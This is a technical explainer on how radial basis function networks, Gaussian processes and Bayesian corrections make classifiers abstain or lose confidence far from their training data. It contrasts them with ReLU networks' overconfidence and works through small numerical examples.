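# Radial basis functions and local prediction as ways for a learner to abstain far from its training data

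## What it means for a learner to abstain outside its training data

In machine learning, a model abstains when it refuses, asks for help or falls back on a safe default instead of making a prediction or taking an action. One reason to abstain is that an input lies far from every training example, which makes the examples a poor guide to the right answer. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, Gaussian processes and nearest-neighbour methods measure how far a new input is from training examples or fixed reference points as part of making a prediction, and this gives some indication of how well the data support the prediction. Ordinary neural networks do not make this comparison, and many of them are highly confident far from their data. The university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists confidence on never-seen data among the problems that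 appeared once machine learning was used in products.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly one-third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally sends a request for confirmation before it moves. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and replies came late, according to a passage of Waymo's account that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduces. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo had planned for a single dark signal. A record of ordinary driving would rarely or never include a large part of a city without signals.

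A car at such a junction can answer (drive on), refuse (stay put) or hand over (ask a person). None of these is safe in itself. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Those cars drove on when they should have held back. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo paused its service there earlier that month after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic. Handing over works only as fast as people can reply. The value of abstaining therefore depends on both when the system abstains and what happens next.

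### Distance and similarity

The *training region* is the part of the input space close to a model's training examples. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. An input that is not OOD can still lie outside the training region if the training set is small.

To say how close is close, one needs a measure of similarity. A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the most common choice is the *RBF kernel*,

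k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the inputs x and x′. The number ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar. (Some papers write γ = 1/(2ℓ²) instead, so a large γ means a short length scale.)

| Distance between the inputs | RBF kernel value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 |
| 1 ℓ | 0.61 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 |
| 3 ℓ | 0.011 |
| 4 ℓ | 0.00034 |
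| 5 ℓ | 0.0000037 |

Because the exponent contains the square of the distance, the value falls slowly at first and then steeply. Between four and five length scales, it drops by a factor of 90.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

In the smallest useful example, each input is a single number. The learner has two training examples, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, and the length scale is 1. Suppose it then receives two new inputs, x = 0.5 and x = 5.

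A learner has grounds to abstain at 0.5 because the input there is equally similar to two examples with different labels, with a similarity of 0.88 to each. It also has grounds to abstain at 5, because the input there resembles neither example. Its similarity is 0.00034 to the example at 1 and 0.0000037 to the example at 0.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap, often because the inputs leave out a feature that would separate them. It can also arise because the model is too simple, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes whose true boundary is curved. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novel inputs arise because no training set contains every situation, sensors break, conditions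 drift over time, and some people construct inputs to mislead a classifier.

The distinction between novelty and ambiguity affects how engineers build such systems. A system can detect novelty by comparing the input with the training inputs, so engineers can add a separate filter that runs before an existing predictor. Detecting ambiguity requires information about the prediction itself. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a separate filter cannot use information about the errors the predictor tends to make.

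*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more examples would reduce it. *Noise*, often called aleatoric uncertainty in the literature, is variation in the outcome that would remain however many examples one collected. If a thousand more examples at x = 0.5 came out half 0 and half 1, the uncertainty there would be noise; if they all came out 1, it would have been epistemic. A learner with only the two original examples cannot tell which is the case. At x = 5 the learner clearly lacks data, though there may be noise there too.

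Epistemic uncertainty does not always grow with distance from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a short example. Suppose a learner considers only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled one out, the learner is certain of the other everywhere, including where it has no data.

In the two-point example, a learner that considers only straight lines and takes the labels as exact must draw the line through both points, so it predicts 5 at x = 5 with no epistemic uncertainty. If the learner also considers curves, infinitely many pass through both points but have different values at x = 5. So a learner will be cautious far from its data only if it considers functions that fit the data but differ there.

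### Chow's reject option

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer back to two papers by the engineer C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise could make one character look like another, and an undetected misreading was costly, so Chow let the machine reject a character and leave it for rescanning or manual inspection.

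Under Chow's rule, the learner computes each class's posterior probability, meaning the probability of that class given the observed pattern. It accepts the most probable class if that class's posterior is at least 1 − t, and rejects the pattern otherwise. If a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1, then t is the loss for a rejection. Chow proved that no other rule has a lower error rate at the same rejection rate.

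The proof assumes that the designer knows the probabilities. Chow took the statistics of the print and the noise as given, but admitted that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get. In the 1970 paper, this assumption lets Chow calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers.

It also has an odd consequence far from the data, which Chow's own example of two bell curves brings out. Let two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, so that the curves sit on the two training points above. Chow's formula then rejects a pattern v when

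|v − 0.5| < ln(1/t − 1).

With t = 0.4 the machine rejects patterns with v between about 0.09 and 0.91 and accepts all others. At v = 5 the posterior of the class centred on 1 is 0.989, and it keeps rising as v increases, so the machine is most confident about the patterns least like its training data.

If the two curves hold at v = 5, the posterior of 0.989 is correct, and about 99 in 100 patterns found there come from the class centred on 1. But patterns near 5 are some 5,000 times rarer than patterns near the midpoint, and the posterior does not reflect this because it compares the classes only with each other. A designer who had fitted the curves to examples near 0 and 1 would also have no evidence about their tails, and the 0.989 depends entirely on the tails. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well, but it was not meant to deal with novelty, and Chow excluded from the problem any pattern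 that no class could produce.

### Radial basis function networks

RBF networks came from a different concern. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, worked at a British defence research establishment and wanted to understand what a neural network does when it generalizes. Their suggestion was that training fits a surface to the known data points, and that generalizing means reading off the surface between them. They then built a network that makes the fitting explicit:

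s(x) = λ₁φ(‖x − y₁‖) + … + λₘφ(‖x − yₘ‖).

Here y₁ to yₘ are fixed reference points called centres, such as the training inputs, and ‖x − yⱼ‖ is the distance from the input x to the centre yⱼ. The function φ turns each distance into a number, and the network learns the weights λ₁ to λₘ. With one centre on each example, requiring the surface to pass through every example gives as many linear equations as weights. For noisy data, Broomhead and Lowe recommended using fewer centres than examples and fitting the weights by least squares. In both cases training reduces to linear algebra, whereas the usual networks of the time needed a slow search that could end in a poor solution.

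Radial basis function networks were not designed for abstention. The definition requires φ to depend on distance, but not to shrink with it. The RBF kernel is the choice of φ that falls to zero, which makes the network relevant to abstention. Lowe (2015) recalls in *Radial Basis Function Networks* that the paper was slow to gain attention, though it had passed 3,000 citations by 2015.

### Measuring refusals

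A model that abstains on everything makes no errors, so an error rate alone is not informative. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the model answers. A *false refusal* is an abstention on a familiar input.

Suppose a model scores its uncertainty by the distance from an input to the nearest training example. Five familiar inputs get scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and five out-of-distribution inputs get 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The model abstains whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

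| Threshold | False refusals | OOD inputs refused | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 10 |

A lower threshold catches the last OOD input but causes another false refusal. Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge the score independently of any threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has five OOD inputs and five familiar ones, which form 25 pairs. The OOD input with a score of 0.5 scores higher than three of the familiar inputs, and the other four OOD inputs score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.92.

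The AUROC of 0.92 does not reflect how rare out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are. If only 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, and the threshold of 1.0 and the refusal rates stay the same, the AUROC is still 0.92. But the model refuses 8 of the OOD inputs and 198 of the 990 familiar ones, so about 96% of its refusals are false. If every refusal goes to a human, nearly all of that person's work is unnecessary.

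### The lack of an agreed definition of OOD

All of these figures depend on someone having already sorted the inputs into familiar and OOD. D'Angelo and Henning note that there is no universal mathematical definition of OOD. Most people would accept the intuitive notion of an observation that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data, but turning it into mathematics requires subjective choices. In practice, each detection method uses its own definition, usually without stating it, by counting an input as OOD if the method's score for it is high. D'Angelo and Henning consider points that are improbable under the distribution of the data or that lie outside its support (the region where the distribution has any probability), but they do not claim that this settles the question. They argue that a guarantee of OOD detection is meaningless without a definition of OOD.

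Even these two criteria can give different results. A normal distribution assigns some probability to every interval, so in Chow's example no pattern lies outside the support. The pattern at 5 is merely improbable, and someone has to decide how improbable a pattern must be before the learner abstains.

Defining familiarity by distance similarly requires choosing a length scale, ℓ. With ℓ = 1, the input at x = 0.5 is close to both training points, so it is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. With ℓ = 0.1 and the same data, the input is five length scales from each point and its similarity to each is 0.0000037, so it counts as unfamiliar. A rule that treated every input between the smallest and largest training inputs as familiar would accept it in both cases.

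## Why confidence falls away from the data in an RBF network but not in a ReLU network

An RBF network and an ordinary neural network can fit the same training examples and still behave in opposite ways far from them. This is because a unit in an RBF network responds to inputs near its centre, while a unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and responds to everything on one side of a boundary, however distant. The most common kind of ordinary unit is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

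When such a network classifies, it computes a score f₁ to f_K for each of K classes and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function,

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The largest of these probabilities is the network's *confidence*. It depends only on the gaps between scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes and a gap of g, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

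### ReLU networks are piecewise linear

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) is a small ReLU network. It equals 0 for x < 0, x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 2 − x for x > 1. It passes through both examples of the previous section, label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1, and its value at x = 5 is −3. A single unit, ReLU(x), also passes through both examples, but its value at x = 5 is 5. The examples do not determine the slope beyond x = 1, but each network continues its last linear piece indefinitely.

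Larger networks have the same structure. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and as long as no unit switches, the whole network is one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Inputs that turn on the same units form a *linear region*, a convex shape with flat sides. A network with finitely many units has finitely many linear regions, so some of them extend to infinity.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out how this affects confidence. Multiplying any input x by a growing factor moves it away from the origin along a ray. A straight line that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

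In that last region, every class score changes linearly along the ray. One class has the largest slope, except on a negligible set of rays where two classes tie, and its lead over every other class grows linearly with distance. Its softmax probability therefore tends to 1. By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, for almost every x and every ε > 0, scaling x by some factor brings the confidence to at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output were constant.

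Suppose the scores of two classes differ by 2x in the last region. The confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, 0.998 at x = 3 and 0.999999998 at x = 10. It rises this way even if there are no training examples beyond x = 1.

The confident answer may still be correct under the theorem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a related result, that ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin, and notes that these networks learn a linear target if their training data are diverse enough. If the true relationship is a straight line, extending it is correct. But confidence rises in the same way whether or not the true relationship stays linear, so the rising confidence is not evidence that it does.

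### Why adjusting the output does not help

*Temperature scaling*, a common way to make a classifier less confident, divides all scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the gap of 2x becomes 0.2x, and the confidence at x = 10 falls from practically 1 to 0.88. At x = 100 it is practically 1 again, so the scaling only moves the overconfidence ten times further out.

Chow's rule rejects an input when the largest class probability is too low. In a ReLU network, that probability is highest on the inputs farthest from the training data, so the rule fails to reject them. Any other method that uses only the class probabilities has the same problem.

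Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) measured the effect on image classifiers in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They multiplied every pixel value in images of random noise by 2,000 and gave the images to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's mean confidence was 98.7% on the noise and 97.1% on real test photographs. As an OOD detector, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.11, or 0.10 after temperature scaling. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a threshold on confidence would have rejected the photographs before the noise.

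### Which inputs and networks the theorem covers

The theorem needs an unbounded domain, but pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to images. They still tested the construction on 10,000 noise images, looking for the smallest factor by which they could multiply each image to get a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they clipped the multiplied images back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95% on every dataset. So ordinary networks can also be very confident about meaningless images within the bounded domain, although the theorem does not prove that they must be.

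Other inputs, such as time, have no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) describes models that predict how severe a patient's disease is from a brain scan, a date and the patient's earlier records. A patient might have records from 2005 to 2008 and want a prediction for 2025. The scan looks ordinary, and only the date is far from the data. Hoffmann and Klein prove that the predicted probability of one disease stage still tends to 1 as the date moves further away. The fixed inputs contribute a constant to each unit in the first layer, so the network reduces to a smaller ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing ones, and Theorem 3.1 applies to that network.

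The argument also depends on the network being piecewise linear, which many current networks are not. *Layer normalization* subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so its outputs stay about the same size even if its inputs grow a thousandfold. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies networks in the limit of infinite width. It shows that some training sets make the expected output grow without limit when the network has no layer normalization, but that a single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set.

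In one experiment with ordinary-sized networks, the training set contained only proteins with a small surface area, and the task was to predict a measure of protein structure. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the same networks without it. On small proteins, the two did about equally well.

A network with bounded outputs can still be very confident. If the gap between its scores levels off at 20, its confidence is 0.999999998. Ziomek and colleagues note that stable extrapolation need not be correct. Their guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. They show that among all the weight settings that fit a training set equally well, some still give a network with layer normalization arbitrarily large outputs.

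Tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples as input and classify new rows without retraining, show another pattern. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), they tend to give the same prediction for all rows sufficiently far from the examples, so their accuracy there is no better than that of a constant guess. The proof covers a model with one layer, while the models in use have several, and it concerns a limit that typical tests do not approach. It also does not show that the constant prediction gives each class equal probability, so the prediction could strongly favour one class.

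### Why an RBF network returns to uniform probabilities

In an RBF classifier with one centre xₗ on each of N training examples, the score of class k is

fₖ(x) = αₖ₁ exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + αₖₙ exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²).

Here αₖₗ is the weight that connects centre l to class k, with l running from 1 to N, and γ = 1/(2ℓ²) sets the width of the kernels. Far from every centre, all the kernels are close to 0, so all the scores are too. Because the scores are nearly equal, each class gets a probability close to 1/K.

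Hein and colleagues knew of no reference for this familiar behaviour, so they stated and proved it as Theorem 3.2. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest centre. Every kernel is then at most exp(−γr²). For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all centres, and let α be the largest such sum over all pairs of classes. No two scores can then differ by more than

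α exp(−γr²).

If all score gaps are at most some number g, every class probability lies between e⁻ᵍ/K and eᵍ/K. To keep the probabilities within ε of 1/K, it is enough that g is at most log(1 + Kε), because the upper limit is then (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε, and the lower limit is no less than 1/K − ε. Setting α exp(−γr²) ≤ log(1 + Kε) and solving for r gives the condition of the theorem:

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

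With K = 10 classes, α = 10 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.21/γ. When γ = 1, every class probability is between 0.05 and 0.15 once the nearest centre is at least 1.79 units away; when γ = 0.01, that distance is 17.9 units. Both distances are about 2.5 length scales, since a smaller γ means a longer ℓ. The weights matter much less than the length scale because they enter through a logarithm. Raising α from 10 to 1,000 only increases the distance from 2.5 to 4 length scales.

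The condition uses the distance to the nearest centre, so if there are fewer centres than examples, as Broomhead and Lowe recommended for noisy data, a training example far from every centre would also receive nearly uniform probabilities. The class scores must also have no added constants. With them, the probabilities far from every centre would tend to the softmax of those constants and could be quite uneven.

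The two-point example shows the contrast with a ReLU network. Let ℓ = 1 and the RBF network's score for each class be 10 times the kernel value of its one example. The middle column of the table below shows the earlier score gap of 2x.

| Input x | Confidence with a score gap of 2x | Confidence of the RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.5008 |
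| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.5000 |

The RBF network's confidence keeps rising past the last example, at x = 1, and peaks at about x = 1.5, because the similarity to the other class's example at first falls faster than the similarity to this one. Most of the drop comes between one and three length scales from the example at x = 1.

### What a uniform output leaves out

At x = 0.5, halfway between the two examples, the RBF network's confidence is exactly 0.5, almost the same as at x = 5. The class probabilities therefore do not distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Both kernel values are high at 0.5 and close to 0 at 5, but the softmax discards this information because it depends only on differences between scores. If the reason for abstaining matters, the system should keep the largest kernel value alongside the class probabilities.

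### Training on noise

RBF networks are harder to train than ReLU networks, and much of the later work has tried to give ReLU networks the same low confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues proposed training for this directly with *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA). Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and training pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on them. The method makes these images by generating random pixels or shuffling the pixels of real images, then blurring and rescaling the result.

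The space of possible images is too large to cover with samples. *Adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET) therefore searches for a version of each noise image on which the network is more confident, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and trains on that version. The idea comes from adversarial training, a defence against small, deliberate changes to an input that mislead a classifier.

Their 2018 results for CIFAR-10 give the mean confidence of each classifier on different inputs:

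| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

When there are ten classes, the ideal confidence on an unfamiliar input is 10%. ACET achieves this on noise and comes close on noise that an attacker has altered, without reducing accuracy. The supplement to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions* gives an example in which ACET also lowered confidence on real pictures. An ordinary digit classifier was up to 99.60% confident that a grey photograph was a digit, while one trained with ACET was at most 40.41% confident.

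But neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of objects. Training on noise helps a network handle noise and some inputs unlike its own data, but not unfamiliar inputs that look much like familiar ones.

Theorem 3.1 still applies to ACET networks because they are ReLU networks. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on handwritten digits, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

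### Adding a model of where the data lie

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the model itself. Their method, which they call *certified certain uncertainty* (CCU), estimates two densities, one for familiar inputs and one for a broad collection of other inputs. Where the two kinds are equally common beforehand, the probability of class k is

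pₖ(x) = [qₖ(x)·d_in(x) + (1/K)·d_out(x)] / [d_in(x) + d_out(x)],

where qₖ(x) is the probability from an ordinary ReLU network, and d_in and d_out are the two densities. If K = 10, the network is completely confident, and the two densities are equal, the result is 0.55. If d_in is a thousand times smaller than d_out, the result is 0.101, whatever the network's confidence.

Each density is a weighted sum of 100 RBF kernels. The kernels for other inputs must be wider than those for familiar inputs, so that d_in falls faster than d_out and d_out dominates far from the training data. Under this condition, Meinke and Hein derive an explicit distance from the training data beyond which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K. They also derive an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around a chosen input, which testing finitely many points in the ball could not establish.

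To test the value of the limit, they drew balls around noise images within which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched these balls for images that raised a method's confidence above its median for familiar images. This attack succeeded every time on all five datasets against *outlier exposure*, which trains a network to give uniform probabilities on a large set of unrelated photographs. It succeeded in at most 3.5% of cases against ACET and never against CCU, as the proof requires.

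The ranking was different on real photographs. For telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.953, CCU 0.942 and an ordinary network 0.873. CCU and outlier exposure used the same collection of unrelated photographs, and their similar scores suggest that this collection accounted for most of the improvement over the ordinary network. CCU's guarantee protects against remote inputs with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not make CCU better at recognizing unfamiliar photographs.

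The fact behind Theorem 3.1 can also help a density model. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond to interventions, places a density on the features of a ReLU network, which are the values in one of its inner layers. As an input moves outwards, it eventually stays in one linear region. Its features then also move outwards in a straight line, and the density at those features tends to 0. The proof assumes that the features' slopes in each region are linearly independent.

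### Averaging over the weights

A trained network has one setting of its weights, though many others would fit the data nearly as well. A Bayesian network replaces the single setting with a probability distribution and averages the predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues used the *Laplace approximation*, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights and wider in directions where the data constrain them less. For two classes it has the approximate effect of replacing the score gap f(x) with

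f(x) / √(1 + (π/8)·v(x)),

where v(x) is the variance of the score gap. Far along a ray f grows in proportion to the distance, and so does the standard deviation √v. Their ratio levels off, and the confidence tends to a constant below 1. With f(x) = 2x and v(x) = 4x², for example, it tends to 0.83. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a distribution over the last layer alone is enough for this. The method can be added to an existing network, and for two classes it leaves the boundary between them where it was.

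How close the constant is to 1 depends on the variance, as the 2020 experiments show. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer version cut mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 1.00. When the network was trained on handwritten digits instead, the same version left confidence at 99.9%, with an AUROC of 0.10. A more elaborate version covering all layers lowered it to 55.6%, with an AUROC of 0.97. These tests had ten classes, and the proof covers only two.

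Hoffmann and Klein applied a last-layer version to their Alzheimer's model in 2026. This version took one or two seconds per patient and substantially improved predictions many years after a patient's earlier records, though the later test data had only 103 observations.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining confidence. That confidence remains because v grows only with the square of the distance, so the paper adds a random function whose variance grows with the cube. The function is drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units. The corrected score shrinks towards 0, and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K.

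Confidence declines more slowly than in an RBF network. If v(x) = 4x² + x³ in the example above, the confidence is still 0.58 at x = 100 and reaches 0.51 only at x = 10,000. The added variance grows with distance from the origin, where the method assumes the data have been centred, so it cannot detect a gap between two groups of examples. To make the correction more sensitive near the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the network's inner layers.

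They then set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. For digits, the correction reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, the share barely changed, from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the correction on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 share to 24.2% but made the probabilities on familiar images slightly less accurate.

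### Neurons with compact support

The remaining approach is to change the units. Barbu and Mou (2021), in *The Compact Support Neural Network*, designed a unit that turns gradually from a ReLU into something close to an RBF unit. Leaving out an optional constant, its output is

max(0, s(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x),

where w is the unit's weight vector, R sets its reach, and s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 0 this is an ordinary ReLU unit, which responds to half of the whole space. At s = 1 it becomes max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), which is positive only within a distance of √R from w. For any s above 0 the unit responds only inside a ball, and the ball shrinks as s rises. This is *compact support*. If every unit in the layer before the output is silent and the output layer adds no constants, all class scores are exactly 0 and the probabilities exactly uniform. An RBF network only approaches that state.

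An RBF unit responds only to nearby inputs, so when the data lie elsewhere it gets no signal about how to improve, and training easily gets stuck. In Barbu and Mou's tests, a network with an RBF layer had an error rate of 18.4% on CIFAR-10, against 6.0% for an ordinary network. Its average AUROC for OOD photographs was also worse, at 0.78 against 0.87, even though its confidence falls away far from the data. To avoid getting stuck, Barbu and Mou trained an ordinary network first and then raised s in small steps, stopping before the errors grew too much. The resulting network had an error rate of 6.2% and an average AUROC of 0.88, slightly behind ACET's 0.90.

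The compact-support layer sits near the end of the network, after many ordinary layers. Its balls are therefore bounded in the space of features that those layers compute, but the set of images that map into them may be unbounded. If the earlier layers map a strange image into one of the balls, the network can still be confident and wrong, as Barbu and Mou acknowledge.

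## How a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel becomes uncertain away from its data

The class probabilities of an RBF network are close to uniform far from all examples and also halfway between two examples with different labels. A Gaussian process gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean, and the variance distinguishes these cases. It starts from a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel sets the covariances of those values, and an RBF kernel makes the values at nearby inputs almost perfectly correlated and those at distant inputs almost independent. Training conditions this distribution on the observed examples.

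### The mean and the variance

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, derive the result for labels with normally distributed noise. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at a new input x has

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) lists the similarity of x to each training input, K is the table of similarities between the training inputs, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the labels.

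The first term of the variance, k(x, x), is the prior variance. For the RBF kernel it equals 1 at every input, because every input has distance zero from itself. The second term is the reduction due to the data, which is large only if x is similar to some training input, so the variance falls well below 1 only near observed points. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical training inputs do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. The mean is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, like the output of an RBF network, and far from the data it returns to the prior mean of 0.

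This variance is epistemic uncertainty about the function. To predict a new noisy label, one adds σ² to it.

For two noise-free examples, let a and b be the similarities of the new input to each example, and let c be the similarity of the examples to each other. The variance is then

1 − (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²).

In the running example, with label 0 at x = 0, label 1 at x = 1 and ℓ = 1, c is 0.607. At x = 0.5, a and b are both 0.882, and the variance is 0.03. At x = 3, a is 0.011, b is 0.135, and the variance is 0.97. At x = 5, the variance is 1 to six decimal places. The midpoint therefore counts as familiar, even though the labels on either side differ, and x = 5 counts as unfamiliar.

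The mean alone would be misleading here. At x = 5 it is 0.0005, almost equal to the label of the example at x = 0, but only because the prior mean is 0. A system has to use the variance to decide when to abstain.

The labels y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the label at x = 1 were 100 instead of 1, the mean at x = 3 would rise from 0.2 to 20, and the variance would still be 0.97. With a fixed kernel, an engineer can therefore work out, before collecting any labels, where the model will be uncertain. But the variance is also no higher when the labels are surprising, such as when the function jumps about between the training inputs in a way the kernel makes very improbable. The labels affect the variance only if they are used to choose the kernel's settings.

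### The length scale decides what counts as far

The same two examples give very different results when the length scale is 10.

| Input x | Mean, ℓ = 1 | Variance, ℓ = 1 | Mean, ℓ = 10 | Variance, ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.98 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 2.91 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.52 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.89 |

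With ℓ = 10, the Gaussian process nearly continues the straight line through the two points, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 at x = 3. Suppose the true function is the small ReLU network from the previous section, which also passes through both points but equals −1 at x = 3. The prediction is then wrong by 94 standard deviations. With ℓ = 1, the error is an unremarkable 1.2 standard deviations. Both models become uncertain far from the data, but the one with the longer length scale does so only at a distance of about 20 units.

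If the length scale is too short, the learner abstains when it doesn't need to. Making it too long causes confident errors, which are usually more dangerous when the learner uses the variance to determine when to abstain.

### Fitting the length scale

The usual method is to choose the length scale that maximizes the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density of the observed labels under the Gaussian process. Its logarithm is

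−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π,

where n is the number of examples. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the first term as a measure of fit to the data and the second as a penalty for complexity. A short length scale allows more functions and so pays a higher penalty. The main alternative is leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from the others and chooses the length scale under which the held-out labels are most probable.

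In the two-point example, leaving out the constant last term, the score is −0.50 for ℓ = 0.1, −0.56 for ℓ = 1 and −47.9 for ℓ = 10. The score for ℓ = 10 is so low because, with that length scale, a change of 1 in the label over so short a distance would be very improbable. The scores for 0.1 and 1 are nearly equal, but the variance at the midpoint is almost 1 with ℓ = 0.1 and 0.03 with ℓ = 1. The score keeps rising slightly as ℓ shrinks towards zero, so maximum likelihood would make every new input unfamiliar. Cross-validation would do the same.

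With more data, choosing the length scale by marginal likelihood can work well. Rasmussen and Williams generated noisy points from a Gaussian process with length scale ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed ℓ at a wrong value and fitted the other settings. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, the function bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points, and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. With ℓ = 3, the noise standard deviation rose to 0.89, and the fit was a slowly varying function plus a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either of these fits.

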